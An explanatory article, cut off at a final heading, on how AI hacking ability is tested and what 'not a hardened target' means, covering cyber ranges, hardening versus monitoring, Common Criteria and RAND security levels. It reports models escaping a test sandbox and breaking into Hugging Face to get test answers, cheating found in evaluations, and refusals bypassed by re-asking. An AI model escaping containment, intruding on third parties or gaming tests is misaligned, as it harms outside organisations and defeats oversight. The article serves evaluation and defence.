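# "Not a hardened target": what the caveat means in claims about AI hacking ability, and what tests against hardened targets show

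## How the hacking ability of AI models is tested

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, run it and react to the result, so people can also use them to break into computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, has measured how well they do this since 2023, and AI companies and specialist firms run their own tests. Reports of a successful break-in often include the caveat that the target was not hardened. Hardening a system means deliberately reducing its weaknesses through patching, strict configuration, isolation and built-in protections. How much the caveat weakens a result depends on what the model attacked, what it had at the start, and who, if anyone, was helping it.

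### One intrusion, stage by stage

An attacker usually needs several steps to get from the open internet to an organisation's secrets. A case that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 shows the usual stages. Models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the sequence from OpenAI's preliminary account.

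The models began with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, the code or sequence of inputs that turns the flaw into an effect, such as running commands on somebody else's machine. Nobody had known of the flaw in this case, which made it a zero-day, meaning a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed when an attacker uses it. Administrators have no update to install against a zero-day. Many intrusions start with simpler methods, such as a stolen password or a deceptive email.

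Breaking in usually gives an attacker only the rights of one ordinary user or program. The models therefore escalated their privileges, obtaining rights closer to an administrator's. They then moved laterally, from one machine to the next. Passwords and keys left on one computer often open another, so *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, counts gathering these credentials as a separate stage. The last stage is reaching the objective, which in a company network is typically control of the domain, the central system that manages who may log in where. In the July case, the objective was to get the solutions to the test the models were taking.

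Two defences can interrupt such a sequence after the attacker is inside. Endpoint protection is software on each computer that blocks or reports suspicious behaviour. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reads the alerts and responds, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network. An organisation that has endpoint protection but no SOC may have nobody to act on an alert.

The stages matter for reading test results because most tests cover only some of them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind start from a seven-stage model of an attack. In each typical attack, they look for the bottleneck, the stage where attackers struggle most and defenders have the best chance of stopping them. They found that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and had paid much less attention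 to evading detection and keeping a foothold. The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, is long out of date, but their criticism is still relevant because an attacker who faces a SOC depends on those neglected skills.

### What the model gets in each kind of test

Many tests are capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs), a format evaluators borrowed from hacking competitions. The player connects to a vulnerable server on which the organisers have hidden a string of text, the flag, and wins by returning it. To grade an attempt, a program only has to compare two strings, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk on the institute's own tests. AISI's puzzles range from tasks for a technically minded novice to tasks for someone with ten or more years in the field. The format helps the model a great deal, because it reveals that a weakness exists, roughly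 where to look, and that somebody has made sure the puzzle can be solved.

A second format starts from a flaw that is already public. The evaluator installs an old, vulnerable version of a real program, and the model has to write an exploit that works on it. This is offensive work, because turning a published description of a flaw into a working attack takes further effort. But the model does not have to discover the flaw, and its training data may include the flaw, the fix or even a finished exploit. *FrontierCyber*, which describes the test suite of the commercial evaluator Irregular, therefore labels such tasks separately from those in which the model must find an unknown flaw in current software.

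Cyber ranges are simulated networks of many machines. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act repeatedly without a person prompting each step, receives a goal such as reaching a protected piece of data. AISI's ranges have mostly contained a planted path, a route to the goal that the builders deliberately included. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the chain of steps begins at the point of initial network access, so the model starts with a foothold inside the network. Asked about this after his talk, Ghanem said that attackers have plenty of ways to gain entry, and that AISI wanted to know what a model could do afterwards. The choice is defensible, but completing a range is therefore no evidence that a model can get in from outside.

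FrontierCyber tests models on current, real systems, including phones, routers, databases and widely used software, without planting any flaws. For each challenge, Irregular specifies the system, the security outcome that counts as success, and the model's starting access, tools, information, and time or token budget. The model chooses how to achieve that outcome. No one knows beforehand how hard the challenge is or whether a usable flaw exists, so Irregular estimates the difficulty before the run and corrects the estimate afterwards based on what the models achieved. A challenge can get easier when someone publishes the flaw, or harder when the maker patches it, so results are comparable only between models that attacked the same version at about the same time.

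A test on a "real system" may still have some protections turned off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how that OpenAI model found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, and built a working exploit for it. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which confines what a web page can do, and says the exploit alone would not fully compromise a browser in its ordinary configuration. The finding is still serious, but it is evidence about one layer of protection, a limit that a headline about "hacking a browser" would leave out.

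The last kind is an authorised test of a system in daily use. AISI used models to test its own cloud infrastructure for a limited time and found misconfigurations. Such a target is clearly realistic, but the test is much harder to repeat and no other organisation's network is quite like it, so a live test is of little use for comparing models. AISI got more conclusive results from the methods in which its staff did more of the work, either by engineering an automated test or by steering the model as it ran.

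### Why evaluators moved from puzzles to ranges

In 2023, many evaluators still tested models with written questions. AISI switched to puzzles early, for practical reasons. It often has only a short time to test a new model before release, and automatic grading saves time. Puzzles from public competitions also provide a human baseline, because hundreds of people have already tried each one and their times are recorded. The drawback of public puzzles is that competitors post solutions online. AISI had commissioned its own puzzles even before it adapted public ones, because it believed it knew better than competition organisers which risks it wanted to measure. To get a human baseline for its own puzzles, AISI has to get people to attempt them.

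Ghanem's larger objection was that puzzles don't resemble real networks. Nearly all of them use Linux servers, whereas company networks are full of Windows machines. A typical puzzle consists of a few containers (lightweight, walled-off software environments) on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. There are hardly any false leads. Puzzles also leave out slow reconnaissance, which takes up much of a real attack, because it is too boring for a game. Very few include monitoring, so the player isn't penalized for conspicuous activity. Ghanem said he would probably want to check first whether a model can avoid getting caught.

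Evaluators could patch each of these faults separately, but AISI chose to build ranges from scratch. It runs many virtual computers on its own physical servers, so a range can include different operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues on one machine that make sense only on another. Such ranges are scarce, Ghanem suggested, partly because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks. Most ranges on the market are for training people, and they tend to give the player few options to teach one weakness at a time.

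Another reason is saturation, which is when the strongest models all pass a test, so evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow test suite. Irregular gives much the same reason in *CyScenarioBench*, which describes another of its tests, and adds that isolated tasks don't capture how each step of a real campaign depends on the earlier ones.

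Ranges address only part of Ghanem's list. He spoke in February 2025 of ranges with realistic defensive tools, but in July 2026 AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also has few ranges, so it treats comparisons between models on them as weaker evidence than comparisons on its much larger set of short tasks. When a model stalls halfway through a range, it is unclear from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or failed to keep track of a long plan.

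### Safeguards, budgets and human help

Developers train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, and add automatic filters and monitoring. If these safeguards stay on during a test, a model may fail because it refused or was blocked, even though it could have carried out the attack. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore usually switch the safeguards off or work around them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), for example, reports results from models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI notes that these results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

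Tests differ from real attacks in other ways too. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's researchers, who add that an attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or act faster than any security team on watch. Safeguards are a weaker barrier in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. One such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

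A model's results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes, evaluators let it use. AISI has allowed 2.5 million per attempt on its easier puzzles, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million on ranges. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the model was still getting further into a range as it approached the 100 million limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a higher limit. A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, so a criminal group could afford many of them.

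Test results also depend on the model's tools and its scaffold, the program that passes the model the output of its commands and keeps it going. Human help can affect the results too. In what Ghanem calls task-based probing, an expert gives the model hints between steps to see how close it is to a solution that it doesn't find alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's view that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all have improved the results of its December 2026 test.

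A success therefore shows that the model can do at least this much under the test conditions, and a more determined user might get more out of it. AISI accordingly describes Mythos Preview as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* relays the same warning about the later OpenAI models.

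A failed test is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part that involved ordinary office computers, so the result did not show that it was weak at attacking industrial systems. Help Net Security reported that by mid-May the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the April result was not a limit on its ability.

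The lower bound applies to targets like the one in the test and is weak evidence about targets with more protections. If an expert supplied hints, the bound is on what the model and the expert can do together. An error in the set-up can also make a test easier than its description. In AISI's December 2026 range, a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended.

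### Who says "not a hardened target"

Evaluators use the caveat "not a hardened target" to state the limits of their evidence. In April 2026, for example, AISI wrote that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Developers use the caveat to classify a model as below a risk threshold. OpenAI's highest cyber level, Critical, lends itself to this use because it requires attacks on hardened systems or targets, according to a paraphrase in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. After an incident, sceptics use the caveat to attribute the break-in to the victim's poor security rather than the model's skill.

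## What makes a target hardened

The term "hardening" comes from the idea of becoming a hard target, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *8.4 Computer Security and Hardening Systems*. How administrators harden a machine depends on its operating system, its role in the organisation and its existing weaknesses, so two networks can both count as hardened while having few protections in common. The measures fall into roughly five groups, and a target can be strong in one and weak in the rest.

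### Five properties that vary independently

Patch state is best understood as a date, because an updated system has the fixes for known flaws that software makers had released by a certain day and none of the later ones. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists four kinds of flaw, roughly from the easiest for an attacker to obtain to the hardest: a flaw whose patch the victim has not installed, a reported flaw with no complete patch, a single zero-day, and ready access to many zero-days. Diligent patching protects against only the first kind, but that protection is still very valuable. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware used flaws identified between 2010 and 2012 to attack systems that were still out of date between 2015 and 2018, and reportedly earned $5.9 million.

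Configuration also matters, because a fully updated server can still accept a default password or run a service nobody needs. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, recommends giving each device one function and removing everything that function does not require. This reduces both patching and the attack surface, which is all the places where an outsider can send the system something and get a response. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding a bug there is a detail.

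A definition of hardening from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only patching vulnerabilities and turning off nonessential services. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, considers that too narrow and also counts measures that make an attack harder but still possible. Many protections inside software work this way. A programmer's mistake in C or C++ can let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers use such mistakes to take control of the program. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into a runnable program, can add safeguards against this, and OpenSSF publishes a guide to the options. A sandbox, such as the one Irregular disabled for its browser test, limits the damage an attacker can do after taking control of part of a program. In both cases the flaw remains, but the attacker needs a better exploit or another flaw.

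The fourth property is how far an intruder can get from one compromised machine. Firewalls between parts of a network limit which machines can reach each other. If an administrator reads email and manages the domain from the same account, powerful credentials end up on an ordinary computer, where an intruder may find them. A separate administrator account, used only on a dedicated workstation, prevents this. These measures lose much of their value if an intruder can bypass them, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers reach what they want.

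Finally, software can block an action automatically. Endpoint protection may stop a suspicious program, and a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. These protections work at any hour, but only on machines that have them installed and only against behaviour that their rules describe.

### Hardened versus defended

A defended target has people or software able to detect an intruder and respond. This is easy to confuse with automated blocking, but the two differ in what happens after a failed attempt. If endpoint protection only deletes a malicious file, the attacker has lost one attempt and learned something about the detection rules. One mistake can end the whole attack if the alert leads somebody to disconnect the machine, cancel the stolen password and search the rest of the network.

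*Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, gives the example of a terminal protected by a numerical code. Users choose a code of at least four digits, without repeated digits or simple runs, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong entries, but the count of wrong entries resets after five minutes, so an attacker who makes only five guesses every five minutes never triggers the lock. At that rate of 60 guesses an hour, finding a four-digit code takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The lock slows the attacker considerably, but an attacker with enough time can still get in because nobody in the example is watching the terminal. A guard who noticed a day of wrong entries could stop the attack.

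Defence also has several parts, any of which can be missing. A company may collect detailed logs that nobody reads. It may have analysts who read every alert but work only in office hours, or who lack the authority to disconnect an important server. The responder may also be an AI system, which could act faster than a person but may need permission for drastic steps. These differences determine how much noise an attacker can make before being stopped. A model that scans every machine on a network and tries hundreds of passwords may do well on an undefended range and fail within minutes on a defended one.

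OpenAI makes the same distinction when it describes its own security. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, it lists infrastructure hardening separately from access controls, limits on outgoing traffic, monitoring, and detection and response systems. But when OpenAI describes dangerous AI capability in the same statement, it refers only to "well-defended systems", which could mean hardened, monitored or both.

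### Resistance depends on the attacker

How hard a target is always depends on the attacker. Forty-two hours of guessing is a serious obstacle for someone who has one hour at the terminal, but a minor one for someone who has a week.

Attackers differ in skill and time, and also in how much each attack costs them. People often measure security by the cost of an attack, such as an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop a working attack on the Chrome browser. RAND warns that such figures mislead when the attacker is a state, because states stockpile attacks and reuse them. Using an existing attack on another victim costs much less than buying or developing it.

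Prior knowledge can substitute for skill. A former employee may know which server holds the secrets and which supplier has a way in, while an outsider would spend weeks finding out. Starting position can also substitute for skill, because someone who already has an account inside the network doesn't have to defeat the protections at its edge. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the simulated network in the next version of Zero Energy, its December 2026 range. The target would be the same in both tests, but a success from outside would be evidence about more of its protections.

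The number of attempts matters especially for AI models. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, and RAND notes that the overall chance rises with many operations. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. With Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly $85 a run, twenty attempts cost about $1,700. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. On a defended network, the first few failures may also alert the defenders, so the attacker may never get to make the other attempts.

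### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Common Criteria formally expresses a product's resistance relative to an attacker. Evaluators look for flaws in the product, try to exploit them, and estimate how much an attacker would need for each successful attack. This estimate, called the attack potential, is the sum of points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 4 for up to a month; 10 for up to three months; 19 for more than six months |
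| Expertise | 0 for a layman; 3 for a proficient person; 6 for an expert; 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public; 3 for restricted; 7 for sensitive; 11 for critical information |
| Window of opportunity (access needed) | 0 for unlimited; 1 for easy; 4 for moderate; 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard; 4 for specialised; 7 for specially made; 9 for several specially made kinds |

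A total of 0 to 9 points means an attacker needs only Basic attack potential. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A manufacturer chooses which attackers the product should resist, and the product fails if those attackers could carry out even one successful attack. The lowest-scoring successful attack determines the result, however good the other protections are. If a product is meant to resist attackers with High potential and evaluators break it with a 21-point attack, they can credit it only with resistance to attackers with Moderate potential.

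The factors can also replace one another, since expertise or equipment may save time. A resistance rating can therefore go out of date when attackers get better tools, even if the manufacturer keeps patching. For example, a flaw that takes an expert five months to find and exploit, using public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, scores 15 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 21 is rated High. If a layman could do the same within a week by using an AI model, the total would fall to 1 if evaluators counted the model as standard equipment, or to 5 if they counted it as specialised equipment because few people have access to it. Both totals are in the lowest band, although the product has not changed.

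The points are conventions, and Common Criteria states that the values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Applying them to a whole company is harder still. Several flaws that each look hard to exploit alone may be much easier to exploit in combination, and evaluators have to judge this for themselves. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, notes in slides on rating attacks against connected devices that multi-part attacks are "not really considered". Attacks on company networks are nearly always multi-part. GlobalPlatform also shows that smartcard evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Separate scores would be useful for AI results too, since a model that needs fifteen hours to work out an attack may produce a script that works on a similar target in minutes.

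Detection plays only a small part in the scheme. It comes under window of opportunity, because long access to a product makes discovery more likely. In the manual's example, regular guard patrols rule out an attack that needs two undisturbed weeks, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a product attackers can reach over a network. The table has no row for a security operations centre (SOC). A good rating therefore measures hardness and gives little information about defence.

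A low-level certificate also says little about resistance to stronger attackers. FMV, the Swedish certification body, explains that evaluators testing for resistance to Basic attackers would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Flaws that only a very capable attacker could use typically go unrecognised. Calling a target "certified" without giving the level is therefore almost as vague as calling it "hardened".

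### RAND's security levels

RAND's scheme is designed for organisations rather than single products. It covers how AI companies can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief needs only the weights, computing power and the model's basic design to run the model without restrictions. RAND divided attackers into five groups by their resources and abilities and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level has a benchmark, a list of the measures that RAND considers the minimum.

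| Level | Whom it should stop | Some measures that harden the system | Some measures for watching and responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multi-factor login, endpoint security software | Access logs, basic incident response |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, frequent updates | Logs of all sensitive interactions, security staff always available |
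| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security | Manual monitoring, automatic detection of anomalies, decoy systems |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four layers | Monitoring logs with hardware protection |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers | Supervised access for everyone |

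The levels combine hardening and defence. That is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its weights safe, but it makes the levels harder to use when interpreting a test. A simulated network with nearly all of SL2's hardening measures but none of its monitoring would not meet SL2.

The attackers covered by SL3 include insiders, so a system at that level has to withstand people who start with legitimate access. RAND advises companies to assume that these attackers have unexpected abilities, such as a zero-day or better knowledge of the system than its developers have. That assumption is the reason for the independent layers, since each has to hold when another fails. A company with excellent protection against malicious code can still lose its weights through bribery, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

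RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, but in practice a company checks itself against a list of measures. To link the measures to the attackers, RAND relied on the judgement of about thirty experts it interviewed. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much less certain than a claim to have reached SL2. The attackers also change over time. If criminal syndicates acquire AI models that find zero-days, SL3 will still mean protection against them, but the 2024 list of measures may no longer provide it.

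Other researchers have still built on the scheme. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Also at RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the levels to the know-how behind AI models. They ask what it would take to secure a particular insight against an adversary of a particular capability, and note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. At such a company, whether the target was hardened depends on whether the attacker was after the weights or the insights.

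### What checklists record

Most organisations use neither scheme and harden their systems from a checklist. A NIST glossary describes proactive cyber defence as a continuous process of managing and hardening devices and networks "according to known best practices". According to a summary by CalCom, which sells hardening software, the steps in NIST's guide to server security include writing a security plan, keeping the operating system patched, and removing unnecessary applications and services. The CIS Benchmarks are detailed lists of recommended settings for particular products. To be certified under Cyber Essentials, a UK scheme, organisations need a set of basic technical controls in place.

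Checklists are useful because people can verify them. An auditor can check whether a server setting is on far more easily than they can estimate what a foreign intelligence service could do to the server. Checklists also show where basic measures have been neglected, as they have been by many real victims. But a completed checklist only shows which measures somebody took, not how long the system would resist a given attacker. For example, two companies can both tick "multi-factor login" even if one has forgotten an old account that still works with a password alone.

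Checklists also let people use the word "hardened" loosely. Under OpenSSF's broad definition, any process that reduces vulnerabilities counts as hardening, so almost every maintained network is hardened to some degree. People can therefore cite the measures a target had to present an AI model as dangerous, or the ones it lacked to play the result down. RAND saw a related problem in general frameworks that let each organisation set its own requirements. Without a shared idea of the attackers, organisations can end up with completely different ideas of robust security.

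### Three hard cases

A company that installs every patch on the day of its release but never looks at its alerts is hardened against known flaws, but it is not defended. It may or may not have good settings and separate administrator accounts. An attacker who has a zero-day or finds a configuration mistake can take weeks and fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. The nearest tested example is Zero Energy, whose protections, as listed by Help Net Security, included single sign-on, a dedicated administration workstation, signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection, but no SOC. It is fair to call such a target hardened if the description also says that nobody was monitoring it. Some of these protections are also more basic than they sound, since single sign-on and commercial endpoint security already appear in RAND's list for SL1.

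The reverse case is an old, unpatched network with an excellent SOC. Nobody would call it hardened, and an attacker could probably enter with exploits that have been public for years. The outcome then depends on whether the intruder reaches the objective before the analysts respond. They may be too late if the objective is a file on the first machine, but they have many chances to notice an intruder who needs several days to reach the domain. An AI model that took over this network would have evaded a capable team or outpaced it, so the sceptic's caveat that the target was not hardened would be true but misleading. The result would be better evidence of stealth than any success on a hardened network without defenders.

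Any statement about how hardened a target is has to specify what the target includes, because attackers seldom keep to the boundary that a defender or evaluator has drawn. Suppose a laptop has an up-to-date, sandboxed browser that would be very difficult to exploit, but also an old media player and an owner who uses one password for everything. The target is hard if the task is to break the browser, but an attacker who only needs to read the owner's files can ignore the browser. Something like this happened to the password manager LastPass. According to RAND, that breach began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program for which a patch had existed for more than two years.

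### A target profile

A target profile is a short list of the protections a target had, the protections it lacked, and where the attacker started. It records details that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The example below is for Larkfield Instruments, a fictional company with 240 employees that makes laboratory sensors. The attacker is trying to get a set of unpublished designs that the company keeps on a research server.

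| Part of the profile | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Patch state | All updates released before 1 October 2026 on office computers and servers | Any updates since 2021 on the computer that controls a test rig |
| Configuration and exposed services | Multi-factor login for staff, no unused services on the servers | Multi-factor login on a supplier's remote-access service |
| Protections inside software | Browser sandbox, standard memory safeguards | Extra isolation for passwords held in memory |
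| Isolation and administrator accounts | Separate research network, separate administrator accounts | Isolation of the backups, which are on the office network |
| Automated blocking | Endpoint protection on office computers and servers | Endpoint protection on the test-rig computer |
| Monitoring | An outside firm reads alerts on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Anyone reading alerts at night or at weekends |
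| Response | The firm may disconnect office computers immediately | Authority to disconnect research servers without a manager's consent |
| Starting position | An ordinary employee's account on an office computer | Administrator rights, any login for the research network |

Suppose an AI model obtains the designs on a Saturday by finding the backups. One commentator could truthfully say that it had beaten a company with up-to-date servers, endpoint protection and a separate research network, and another could just as truthfully call the company a soft target. The profile settles most of the disagreement. The model never had to enter the research network, so the result is no evidence that it could get past that isolation. It started with an employee's account, so it didn't have to break in from outside. Nobody was reading the alerts on a Saturday, so the result doesn't show whether it could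 avoid detection.

If the model instead reached the research server on a Tuesday morning, while the outside firm was watching, the result would be much more serious, even though the company and its security products would be the same. If the analysts saw an alert at nine and were still waiting at noon for a manager's consent to act, the model would have benefited from a slow procedure. If no alert appeared, the model would have avoided or deceived the monitoring, which is a more worrying ability because it would also work against companies with faster procedures.

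The profile describes only the target and the starting position, so a reader also needs to know the model's tools, its token budget, anything it knew about Larkfield beforehand, any human help, and the number of attempts. The profile can be the same whether the model succeeded once in three runs or once in three hundred. A patient attacker might not mind 299 failures on an unwatched weekend, but on a Tuesday each one would give the outside firm a chance to notice the attack.

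## What success against a weakly defended network shows

In the spring of 2026, AISI had two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and neither had defenders. When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI attached a caveat to the result.

### Two ranges with nobody watching

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The objective is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes scanning the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has seven steps, according to Help Net Security.

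In April, AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, and the model finished three. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 and well short of the goal. Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. It noted that its staff had explicitly directed the model to attack. Because the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alerts, AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI did not conclude that the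 model would fail against such systems, or even that it probably would.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives the new results, which the table shows alongside the earlier ones.

| Model | When AISI reported it | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
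| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Never finished |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April 2026 | 2 of 10 | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Never finished |

The checkpoints had only ten attempts each, so the rise from three completions to six could be due to chance. If both had a 45 per cent chance of finishing each attempt, a gap of three or more would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that is better evidence of improvement.

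The two versions of Mythos confused the public debate. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at developing exploits. People who said Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were about equal were not necessarily wrong, because some published comparisons used the early version.

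GPT-5.5 has two published counts on The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's original figure of 2 in 10, and AISI's May post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the change. AISI may have run the model again or tested a different version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the model in AISI's chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber, which may mean it was a different version, but AISI's own text says only GPT-5.5. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, because a model that finishes a quarter of its attempts would score 2 in 10 about as often as 3 in 10. Either count shows that GPT-5.5 can finish the range, but neither is a good basis for ranking it against the earlier Mythos checkpoint.

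### The caveat as an argument

People usually state the caveat in half a sentence, which makes it hard to see what they are assuming. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The model beat a target, T.
2. T lacked certain defences, D.
3. The targets that matter have D.
4. D would have stopped the model.

So the success shows no ability against the targets that matter.

Premise 4 is stronger than this conclusion needs. If the important targets have D, and D would have stopped the model, then the model would fail against those targets, at least if it attacked them in the same way. To conclude only that the test did not show an ability, it is enough that D might have stopped the model, which is much easier to support. AISI's caveat makes only this weaker claim. An argument that the model is harmless to important targets needs premise 4 itself and some evidence for it.

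The claim that the model beat the target also needs checking, though people seldom dispute it. A model can sometimes reach the goal of a test through a fault in the test, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A completed run is good evidence of hacking ability only if someone has checked how the model completed it. "Beat" can also describe very different success rates. A model that completes three runs in ten can finish the task, but an attacker with only one chance could not rely on it.

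The Last Ones lacked several kinds of defence. Its builders put flaws in the network and arranged them into a chain, without the patching and careful configuration that could have broken it. The network also had no defensive tools to block the model and nobody to respond to an alert. But it was divided, and the model had to cross four subnets to reach a protected database. Dismissing the whole range as "not hardened" gives the model too little credit for doing so.

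### Does serious harm require a hardened target?

Which targets matter depends on the harm. To steal the weights of a leading AI model or the plans of a weapon, an attacker would probably have to break into a network with strong protections and a security operations centre. But extortionists such as the SamSam group can choose victims who have neglected their updates, so weakly defended networks are the targets that matter for this kind of crime.

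Weakly defended networks are common. Engadget reported in December 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned that attackers could compromise a portion of British business networks. After the April test, AISI advised organisations to install updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, which implies that some do not already do so.

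Real intrusions by AI models have caused harm, even if the victims' systems were not hardened. In the July 2026 incident, the models got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, partly by using credentials that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The models broke into a company that other people depend on, even if sceptics are right to blame Hugging Face's security. Engadget also reported that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack.

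Weakly defended networks also matter because an attacker can afford to try many of them. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range would cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models are much weaker than Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. But open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If a later open-weight model can finish a range like this one, the owners of weakly defended networks will have a serious problem, even if no model can breach a hardened network.

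Premise 3 is therefore reasonable in an argument about the most valuable secrets but false in one about cybercrime in general. A commentator who says that an AI model "only" beat a soft target has to say which argument they are making.

### Would the defences have stopped the model?

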